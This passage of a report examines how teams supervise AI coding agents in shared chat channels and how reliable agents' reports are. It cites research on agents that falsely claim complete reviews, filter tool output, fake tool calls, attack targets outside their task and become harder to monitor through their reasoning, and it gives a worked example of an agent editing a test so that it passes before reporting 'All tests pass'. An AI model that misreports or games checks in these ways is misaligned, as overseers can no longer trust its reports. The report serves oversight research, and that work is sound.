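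Naming a reviewer cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%, with no significant change in how long reviewers looked at each one. One developer worried that the extra assignments would delay other reviews, but there was no sign of that. Meta adopted the method for all reviews assigned only to a team. The experiment shows that a specific person responds sooner than a group does, which matters if an agent is heading in the wrong direction. It measured speed, so it can't show whether the named reviewers found more defects.

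A team can apply this to code channels by naming one owner for each session, who must read the diff and answer the agent's questions. Slack records who started a session, but that person may have gone to bed. In the two o'clock example, the on-call engineer should post a message that everyone can see, saying that they are taking over. Other members can still contribute, preferably with a specific task, such as checking the database change.

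Ownership also matters when several agents share a channel. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch nearly all cases, but the cost goal made that impossible. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. Agents on teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore the failures they found or treat them as somebody else's job.

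A group chat for all nine agents helped somewhat with two of the models on this task but did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent with authority to change any file. The original gap was only about one and five points on two less capable models, so the problem doesn't affect every team equally. These were teams of agents, not human watchers, but people who add a second or third agent to a code channel can't count on the agents to supervise one another just because they can all post there.

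### Noise

Developers were already receiving many automated messages before coding agents arrived. Open-source projects use bots to comment on pull requests, for instance to report test results or outdated components. Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Disturb Me*, interviewed 21 people who maintained such projects, contributed to them or built bots. Noise was the most frequent complaint, and 12 of the 21 raised it.

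Interviewees described bots that commented too often, interrupted conversations with dense text and large graphics, or opened pull requests that nobody wanted. They missed important comments from people among so many automated posts. Eight said that having several bots on one project made things worse, and one recalled a project where 30 bots posted independently. After an outage, one bot posted a burst of all the comments it had missed. In *Quality Gatekeepers* (2021), maintainers reported that code review bots met their expectations, for example by reducing maintenance work, but also brought noise and drove away some newcomers.

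People disagree about what counts as noise. Wessel and colleagues found that a long explanation could irritate an experienced maintainer but help a beginner, although one interviewee feared that large comments would put beginners off too. A designer and a security engineer may be reading the same updates in a code channel, so no single level of detail will suit everyone.

*Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub* (2022) describes two remedies, a mediator bot that organises other bots' posts and a separate interface for bot output. A code channel is a version of the separate interface, with long output in its own channel and short updates sent back to the original message. This keeps the team's main channel readable, but a team with twenty active sessions now has twenty more channels. People who receive too many notifications may stop reading them, including important ones. One of Wessel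 and colleagues' interviewees said developers would rather have a status indicator or a link than a comment full of information. An agent could therefore keep routine progress in the status and tabs, and post a message only when its plan changes or it needs a decision.

### Instructions and approvals from several people

Any member of a code channel can post in it, and the agent receives every message. Slack adds no permission check between the person and the agent. If Priya asks the agent to keep the old login page as a fallback, and ten minutes later a colleague tells it to delete all unused pages, the agent has to decide whether the second message overrides the first.

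Language models are poorly prepared to take instructions from several people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training data normally assigns every instruction to a single "user" role. When several people write to a model, the software usually merges their messages into that role and adds names to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on conflicting requests from simulated colleagues. In one example, a chief executive halts the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue it. The AI had to choose which instructions to follow, based on the company's interests and each person's authority, and lost points both for accepting an invalid request and for refusing a valid one.

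Performance fell substantially when users' instructions conflicted, even though the models could see each person's role and authority. That makes the result more worrying for ordinary chat channels, where people seldom state who outranks whom. However, real teams often settle disagreements in a meeting, which simulated users can't do. The agent then needs to hear the outcome from someone it can recognise as having the authority to decide.

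Approvals are harder still, because people in a chat channel use phrases like "looks good" loosely. A designer may mean that the button is the right colour, and the agent may treat the message as permission to merge the change. Slack leaves such decisions to the agent's authorisation rules and the permissions in the version-control system. According to Steigman and Bowman, high-stakes changes can go to a person for approval in the channel, but a team still has to decide which changes qualify and whose approval counts. Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer* describes a sensible division of labour, in which a product manager asks an agent to work on a bug, then brings in an engineer who checks the diff, runs the preview and gives the go-ahead.

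Software can enforce such a division. CNOE (2026), an open-source project, documents a system in which an administrator can make several agents and tools available through one Slack channel. To use them, each channel member must also pass checks based on their team, the channel and the resource. *Harness-MU* (2026) proposes a harness that stores a fixed set of permissions for every user. For each user and situation, a function returns one if the policy authorises access and zero if it doesn't. The result doesn't depend on how confidently somebody phrases a request. For the most serious actions, the repository should also require approval from a named person, so that a misunderstood chat message can't release a change on its own.

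Social obstacles may remain even where the permissions are clear. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) found that writing teams regarded the profiles of their shared AI agents as personal territory and the agents' output as common property. If programmers feel the same way, a colleague may correct the agent's code but hesitate to redirect an agent that Priya set up. The owner therefore has another reason to say at the start what help is welcome.

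### Confidential material and visibility to managers

An agent may have access to files that some people in its channel aren't allowed to read. If it posts a diff from a restricted repository or a log with customer records, everyone in the channel can see it. A code channel opened from a public conversation is public by default, so people who join weeks later may also find the material through search. Slack doesn't let anyone open a code channel from a channel shared with another company, which prevents one obvious kind of leak.

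The agent can also disclose information in conversation. In another test by Yang and colleagues, a model controlled access to data, such as a salary database, that only some users were allowed to see. The tests included people who falsely claimed to be authorised, and privacy violations increased over repeated exchanges. An agent can't reveal confidential data it never receives, so limiting its access is safer than instructing it to be discreet.

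Material posted in the channel also leaves Slack, because the agent is a third-party app whose provider processes the messages on its own systems under its own terms. Slack's encryption and retention controls apply only to Slack's copy. If someone pastes an access key into the channel, deleting the message may not remove the provider's copy, so the team should replace the key.

A code channel exposes people's working habits as well as company data. Slack lets users browse public code channels they haven't joined, and promotes this as a way to learn from teammates. A manager can use the same list to read a developer's prompts, see how often the agent misunderstood them and find out who needed help. Newland's colleagues at GitHub valued visibility because it taught people how to do the work. But a developer who expects a manager to judge each attempt may prefer to experiment in a private terminal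 and open a channel only once they have a solution they are willing to show. The team would then miss the early discussion, when wrong assumptions are easiest to correct. Managers can reduce that risk by agreeing not to use the channels for performance reviews, and developers can keep exploratory work in a private code channel with a few colleagues who know the subject.

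## What must a display show for a supervisor to find a mistake?

A supervisor can check an agent's work by reading the full trace or a summary of it. The full trace contains the faulty step, but that step may be one of several hundred, and few people have time to read them all. A summary takes a minute to read but may leave the faulty step out. Designers have tried several ways to solve this problem, with mixed results.

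### Output speed and reading speed

Coding agents write six to nine times as fast as people read, judging by median output speeds. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers and found a median of 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, according to *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert's meta-analysis of 190 studies. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) converts this reading speed to roughly 5.3 tokens per second, since a token is about three quarters of an English word.

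That ratio overstates the gap for someone following a live session. The token counts include the model's hidden reasoning, which made up about 41% of Codex's output, and agents spent about 60% of their working time waiting for tools. Averaged over the full time spent on requests, output falls to about 19 tokens per second, or 11 if two fifths of that is hidden reasoning. Even 11 is twice reading speed, and it excludes tool output. At the median step, the model wrote 214 tokens and received 875 new ones, including tool results. Brysbaert's reading-speed figure is also for ordinary prose, not code or error messages.

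Most sessions are short enough to read. The median session in TraceLab had 25 tool calls, but the average was 101, and one session in a hundred had more than 1,400. The developers who were recorded came from the researchers' own circle, so their habits may be unusual. A much larger sample suggests that long sessions are common elsewhere too. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, reports 761 million model calls in 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, or about 59 per session, compared with 84 model calls per session in TraceLab.

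### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Even a supervisor who reads everything may not realise what it means. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied how pilots keep track of a flight, described three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and predicting what will happen next.

Suppose Priya asks her agent to lock an account after five failed logins and email its owner. The test output ends with "41 passed, 1 skipped". Priya perceives the problem if she notices the skipped test. She understands it if she knows that this was the only test of the email, so the other 41 don't show whether customers will receive one. She projects its consequences if she realises that a customer who gets locked out tomorrow may not know why.

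A live log mainly helps with perception. Priya has to supply the understanding from what she remembers of the task and the code, and she can't project far ahead without it. Long and colleagues saw a similar gap when they tested a dashboard for supervising several agents. Participants became better at noticing when an agent needed them. But when asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference, four chose the dashboard and three chose their ordinary tools. The study didn't measure whether they could tell good code from bad.

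### What people missed in an ordinary trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured whether people could find an agent's mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used a research interface called Magentic-UI to supervise a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser. Magentic-UI shows the agent's plan, a text entry for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. A coding agent's trace is similar, but has diffs and test output in place of most of the screenshots.

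In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

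Another task was to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site. Five of the ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section. One of nine pizza orders also went wrong.

In the aquarium task, the agent made a choice that the request had left open, or filled a gap with a guess, and carried on. The trace recorded this like any other step. Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and many looked only at the final answer unless something about it seemed odd, so they could miss a plausible but wrong price. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

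People also disagreed about what counted as a mistake. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing and considered the result good enough. A display can show that a recipe is missing, but the user has to decide whether that matters.

### Flowchart, citation and specification

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to summarise a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and could open the full trace at any time.

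| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants did worst with the flowchart when the agent's answer was wrong. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process easy to see but hides how well the agent carried out each step. The same could happen with code, because "Read the login code, edit it, run the tests" fits a bad fix as well as a good one.

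The specification display directed attention to the result. It also showed what the agent could not find, and one participant ranked it first for that reason. But participants took longest with it and returned to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display. Some struggled to connect the separate items to what the agent had done. Eight participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking. On average, the full trace came first and the specification second, although participants liked the full trace least overall.

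The accuracy figures are only a rough guide because each display had its own three tasks, and the specification may have had easier ones. The researchers chose the specification for further testing partly because participants preferred it.

### The combined interface

The third study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface built around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could select a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot in the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each interface, two correct and two wrong, and had about five minutes for each answer.

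Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. For example, participants who correctly recognised an error averaged 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. Dividing the 41-second difference by the spread of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction, and the sign is negative because the time went down. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

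| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer, when participants found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Confidence when participants missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

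The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 errors with each interface. The difference came from the correct answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The new interface helped people recognise errors sooner, but they didn't find any more of them.

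The rise in confidence is the most worrying result, because a confident supervisor who has missed an error has less reason to look again or ask a colleague. The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had added the ticks by hand, following the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

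All of these estimates are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy, meaning the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. Of the results in the table, only the rise in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly. That interval is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and the calculation treats these as independent even though the same 12 people used both. Many participants also redid the tasks themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy.

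### A graph of what changed

A coding supervisor also needs to know where a change fits into the project. Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested a graph for this purpose in *Vibe-GUIDE*. The graph sits beside the agent chat and shows the project as a handful of modules, such as "Budget Tracking & Alerts", joined by arrows that describe how they work together. A separate language model draws the graph from the code and updates it after each change. Modules blink while the agent reads or edits their files, and the changed ones stay highlighted until the developer's next request. The developer can open a module to see its features or ask for a change in the graph itself.

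Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 16 developers to use the agent with the graph or with chat alone, eight in each group. Each developer had the agent build three features, with 15 minutes for each, and then took a test on how the code worked. All the features passed their acceptance tests in time, but neither group understood the code well. The median score was 6 out of 16 with the graph and 5.5 with chat alone, even though developers could look through the project during the test.

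The researchers compared the groups with Cliff's delta, which pairs every graph user with every chat-only user. It is the share of pairs in which the graph user scored higher minus the share in which the graph user scored lower, so it runs from −1 to 1. For the main test score it was 0.03, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.53. Graph users scored higher on how components relate to one another (0.45) and lower on exactly where things are in the code (−0.45), but the intervals for both include zero. A model marked the answers, and no human checked its marking.

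The clearest difference was in task time. Chat-only developers took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while graph users took only 0.4 minutes longer. Chou and colleagues suggest that the graph helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. Graph users also trusted the agent slightly less, possibly because they saw more of its weaknesses or because the interface was unfamiliar.

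Developers mainly used the graph to orient themselves. Of their 241 actions in it, 205 opened modules or details. They sent 43 of their 47 requests to the agent through chat. After 19 updates that named the affected modules, they inspected one of those modules or its connections only nine times before moving on. They wanted diffs and tests to judge whether the code was correct, and all eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. The study didn't measure how many errors they found. Priya can see from a highlighted module that a login fix has reached the order system, but she still has to open the diff to find out whether the change is harmful.

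### Evidence that suits the task

Wang and colleagues argue that the form of the evidence should depend on the task and the person. Tests work well when a program should return a definite result, but they are less useful for a page layout or an exploratory data analysis, where it is hard to define a pass in advance. For such work, Wang and colleagues propose evidence that people can interpret directly, such as visual previews and interactive summaries.

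To check a new page layout, Priya could compare screenshots from before and after the change, on both a phone and a large screen. For a sales analysis, a chart alone might not show that the agent had discarded half the orders, so she would also need the number of rows left after each step. If the agent claims to have made a search faster, she needs timings for the same searches on the old and new versions.

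The evidence should also suit the reader. Wang and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers preferred to inspect the implementation, while novices relied more on explanations and visible results. In a code channel, a designer might open the preview while Priya opens the diff. The designer could then miss a flaw in how the code stores passwords, which the preview doesn't show, and Priya could miss a problem with how the page looks, which is hard to judge from a diff. Matching the evidence to the reader is sensible but still needs testing, ideally by giving people the same faulty change with different forms of evidence.

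### What to put at the top

The evidence best supports starting with a list of requirements, with unmet or unknown ones first. The specification display did best in the second study, and requirements were central to the combined interface. Assumptions should appear beside the requirements, because several of the aquarium errors were assumptions and two participants in the second study used the list of assumptions to find errors. But no experiment has separated the effect of these lists from that of the links and highlights around them.

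Three other items have less support. The display should include actions outside the plan because a supervisor who approved the plan isn't expecting them. Three participants in the first study asked to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the previous one. The display should also include irreversible actions because the supervisor may have little time to limit the damage, for instance by restoring a backup before the system overwrites it. Magentic-UI asks for approval before such actions, but the trace studies didn't test a report that lists them.

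Even with a complete trace, a supervisor can easily overlook checks that the agent didn't run, because a test that never ran leaves no entry. The closest evidence is that participants wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. A report can compare the tests that ran with the project's full list of tests to show which ones didn't run.

### A long run turned into a report

Suppose Priya's request for account locking has four requirements: the site should lock an account after five failed logins, unlock it after 15 minutes, email the owner, and show the same error message after every failed login so that strangers can't tell which accounts exist. The agent works for 64 steps. At TraceLab's median of 875 new tokens per step, the trace would take almost three hours to read. In its closing message, the agent says that account locking works and the tests pass.

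A report on the same run could fit on one screen. In this invented example, each entry links to the step or test output behind it. "Tested" means the combined interface included this kind of item, though that interface did not help people find more errors. "Proposed" means the trace studies didn't test this kind of item.

| Item | Entry | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement not met | Locked accounts show a different error message (step 31) | Request compared with the diff | Tested |
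| Requirement unknown | The code for the email exists, but no email has been sent (step 44) | Test output | Tested |
| Requirements met | Tests pass for locking after five failures and unlocking after 15 minutes (step 58) | Test output | Tested |
| Assumption | The site counts failures per account, so a stranger who knows a customer's email address can lock that customer out (step 19) | Trace and diff | Tested |
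| Outside the plan | The agent upgraded the email library, which order confirmations also use (step 40) | Changed files compared with the plan | Proposed |
| Irreversible action | The agent deleted 2,312 rows from the team's shared test database and made no backup (step 27) | Harness log | Proposed |
| Checks not run | The email test was skipped, and the order tests did not run after the upgrade | Test output compared with the project's test list | Proposed |

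Priya can now ask the agent to correct the error message and run the missing tests. She can also decide whether the site should count failures differently, and find out whether a colleague needed the deleted rows. The entry on assumptions helps with projection because it gives the consequence as well as the choice. No study has established the best order for the entries, and Priya might want the deletion at the top if her colleagues are using the database that evening.

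To produce such a report, the software would first turn the request into a list of requirements and let Priya correct the list before the run. It could then take the deletion from the harness's log and the skipped test from the test output, without relying on the agent's closing message. Assumptions are harder to extract, because an agent may make a choice without saying so. A second model could look for them by comparing the request with the diff, but it might miss some. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their lists by hand and warn that an automatic version would make its own mistakes and need its own evaluation.

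The wording should make those limits visible. Priya learns more from "two tests pass" than from a green tick, because she can ask what the tests cover. Two participants in the third study worried that the overview had left something out when it listed few or no assumptions. For an empty list, "none detected" would be more accurate than "none", since the software may have failed to find any.

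## How far can a supervisor rely on what the agent says about its own work?

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the trace, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the live browser view in the panel next to the text showed only two.

### Three kinds of evidence

The trace entry described what the agent had done, and the cart showed the result. Interfaces for coding agents also mix descriptions of the agent's work with evidence of its results, often on one screen and in the same typeface.

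The agent writes some of what a supervisor sees, such as messages, summaries, stated reasons and the "done" label in a code channel. A supervisor can use this text to learn what the agent was trying to do, but it is only the agent's claim about what happened.

The harness records other entries, such as commands, edits and exit codes. These show that a command ran and what it printed. The strongest evidence usually comes from checks that the agent doesn't control, such as a test run on a separate server with tests the agent can't edit, or a colleague trying the feature.

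The harness's records are more reliable than the agent's text, but the agent chooses the commands and can limit what they print. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker called Biome and filtered its output, leaving only "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but Biome can print the same summary when it has found errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

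Agents have also tampered with records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of the attack that OpenAI's agents made on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### How often agents overstate their work

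The best estimate of how often agents misreport their work in everyday use comes from Yang and colleagues. They examined one work report from each of a random sample of coding sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the session's record or went beyond what the record established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained several.

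The developers in SWE-chat had agreed to log their work on public projects, so company projects may differ. Yang and colleagues also left claims unresolved when they couldn't settle them from the record, so the true share in their sample could be higher.

A separate set contained 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the success of the task. Often the agent had done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the pull request was unchanged. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version. A supervisor looking for invented tests would have missed both errors, because the tests and the health check were real.

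Asking the agent to check again may not help. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked the agent to confirm item by item that a feature worked. The agent replied that all ten tasks were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

Smyth and colleagues measured a narrower kind of claim under controlled conditions. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, in which an agent must review a set of files. All the files fit within the models' input limits. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, but agents still left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs.

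A language model then compared each agent's report with the list of unread files. Of the reports from incomplete runs, 53% falsely claimed a complete review, 27% didn't mention the gap, and 20% disclosed it. The table gives the results for four of the twelve models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
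|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The ranking depends on whether omissions count as false reporting. Grok 4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims of these four models, but it did not mention the gap in more than half its runs. A supervisor who assumes there are no problems unless the agent reports one would be misled by Grok 4.6 more often than by any of the others.

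Agents that left files unread missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the material. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, compared with 32% for agents that had read from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates don't apply to all coding work, because the researchers designed the tasks to require unusually thorough reading and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Requiring agents to delegate to subagents increased the number of files read, but for every model tested this way, at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Delegation can also add another unreliable report, because the main agent may repeat what a subagent claims without checking it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can do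 this in the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks).

An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that built or improved other agents. In all nine reports that the record did not support, the agent claimed to have completed the task. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program whose final version it had never run.

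### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests. One measures how often final responses in coding tasks misrepresent completed actions, access to tools, verification or work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's rate was four times Astra's. The other gives the model a task that normally needs a search tool, makes the tool unavailable, and measures how often the response doesn't acknowledge that the tool is missing. Sol's rate was ten times Astra's.

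OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standing instructions its products include to discourage it. The results are evidence of improvement, but a Codex user can't use them to estimate how many reports will be false.

A simulation based on 54,218 past tasks by OpenAI's own staff is closer to normal use. Each model continued the same tasks, and a monitoring model flagged misaligned behaviour. Astra received low-severity flags on 13.6% of tasks and Sol on 19.5%. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as an example of low-severity behaviour, but the flags also cover other problems, so these percentages aren't rates of false reports.

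Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's Astra card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly, although their example was a test of factual errors.

Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, quotes Anthropic's system card as giving a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Claude Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. These second-hand figures are hard to interpret without the test's definition. Fable 5 also made false claims in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs, so a low rate on one test doesn't show that a model's reports are generally trustworthy.

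The problem may persist because of how models are trained. If the system that scores a model during training can't verify the work, it may reward a convincing report. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed such scoring for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

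### When "all tests pass" is true but misleading

Suppose Priya's site locks an account for 60 minutes after five failed logins, and she asks her agent to shorten this to 15. A colleague has already written a test that locks an account, moves the clock forward 15 minutes and expects the login to work. The agent changes the setting, but a second file still overrides it with 60. This is the harness's record of what follows:

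| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15:02 | Agent runs the tests | Exit code 1; 41 passed, 1 failed |
| 15:04 | Agent edits `test_login.py` | Waiting time in the test changes from 15 to 60 minutes |
| 15:05 | Agent runs the tests again | Exit code 0; 42 passed |
| 15:06 | Agent ends its turn | Message: "All tests pass" |

The message is literally true, but customers still have to wait an hour. Whether Priya discovers this depends on which display she opens.

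| Display | What Priya sees | Does it expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | "All tests pass" | No |
| Dashboard status | "Finished" | No |
| Last exit code | 0 | No |
| Diff | The test now waits 60 minutes | Yes, if she reads the changes to the test file |
| Full event list | A failure, an edit to the test, then a pass | Yes, if she reads the events in order |
| Separate run with the original test | 1 failed | Yes |

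The separate run is the hardest to overlook because it produces a failure even if Priya hasn't noticed anything wrong. The event list then helps her work out what happened. A useful dashboard would show both in one line: "42 tests passed after the agent changed one; the original version of that test fails."

An agent sometimes has a good reason to edit a test. If Priya had asked for a longer lock, the agent would have been right to change the waiting time in the test. The software can detect the edit, but someone who knows the request has to decide whether it was justified.

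### What displayed reasoning adds

The record shows that the agent changed the test, but not why. If the reasoning before the edit reads "the site locks accounts for 60 minutes, so this test is out of date", the agent probably misunderstood the request, and Priya can correct it in a sentence. If it reads "changing the test is the quickest way to get a pass", she should check its other tests. OpenAI notes that it can be hard to tell an honest mistake from deliberate misbehaviour by actions alone.

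But the model generates its reasoning as text, just as it generates its closing message, and that text may sound sensible and match the action while leaving out what led to it. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' explanations omitted what had driven their answers.

Reasoning about a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to provoke violations, Astra always considered in its reasoning which targets were within its task, but it still often attacked others. Astra sometimes suspected that the exercise was a simulation, which may have affected its choices. Even so, a supervisor who reads "I must stay within the task" has to check the next command before concluding that the agent did.

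OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the drop in flags in the Codex simulation harder to interpret, because OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging the models' reasoning. A suspicious passage in the reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

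### Tying claims to records

In Priya's case, the dashboard could replace "Finished" with a fuller status computed from the harness's events, such as "Turn ended, last test run passed, one test file changed". That would give her a reason to open the diff. The harness's events still wouldn't show whether she wanted 60 minutes. And if the agent changes tests in most tasks for good reasons, she may soon ignore the notice.

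Reports can also link each claim to the command, output and exit code behind it. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check and anything still unverified. One agent in their study had tested a plugin's startup with a stand-in for the real program, OpenCode, and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. The report they suggest instead gives the result of the limited test and adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

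A link can lead to a genuine record that doesn't support the claim. The "deployed and healthy" report could have linked to a real health check, and a hurried reader might have accepted it. Software could catch that mistake by comparing the version in the health check with the version containing the fix. Software would have more difficulty detecting that a test with a stand-in doesn't establish how the real program behaves.

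Yang and colleagues warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because an agent could then do well by reporting almost nothing. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but one of them, a button, didn't have it. A good correction would remove the button from the list and keep the other six. Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether better reports improve supervisors' decisions.

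A supervisor can avoid relying on the agent's account by having a separate server run the tests. The server should test the exact version the agent hands over, since the agent may have edited the code after its last test run. It should also use tests that the agent can't change. If the request changes what the software should do, some of the old tests should fail, and a person has to update them or approve the test changes the agent proposes.

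Passing tests can also create too much confidence. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated test results as guarantees of correct code. Tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to check. The 225 tests that passed before the agent pushed to the wrong repository couldn't show where the agent would push the code.

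Finally, a second model can compare the report with the record. Yang and colleagues built such a checker, FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra and instructions based on the kinds of error they had found. It gives a judgement on each claim, with evidence. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports and compared it with the same model given only a short request to find unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Short request |
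|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 87% | 60% |
| Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | 91% | 79% |

FaithDetector, for example, correctly flagged an agent's claim of "infinite scroll" for a list that loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. It also raised false alarms. One report stated that an installation command had created a particular file, as the command normally does, and FaithDetector flagged the statement because nobody had confirmed the file was there.

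The checker still missed 13% of unfaithful claims, and the test excluded claims that the human annotators couldn't settle from the record. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotations may share some of the checker's errors, and warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect checker could teach them to evade it. So they want a person to examine the evidence and make the final decision, particularly before a deployment or security approval.

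## How closely do people watch, and what do they miss?

Interviews, usage records and one controlled experiment suggest that people mostly check an agent's work after it has finished, and that they often miss errors the tests don't reveal.

### Before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The researchers asked what each developer did before, during and after an agent's run, and identified four forms of oversight.

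| Form of oversight | What developers do | What they find difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Write standing instructions and forbid certain actions before giving the agent a task | They feel they have little control over how the agent really works |
| Co-planning | Draft a plan with the agent, split the task into small parts, and sometimes write the crucial piece of code themselves | They can't tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
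| Real-time monitoring | Read the action log or the agent's reasoning, and pause or stop the run | An agent that has gone off course is hard to bring back |
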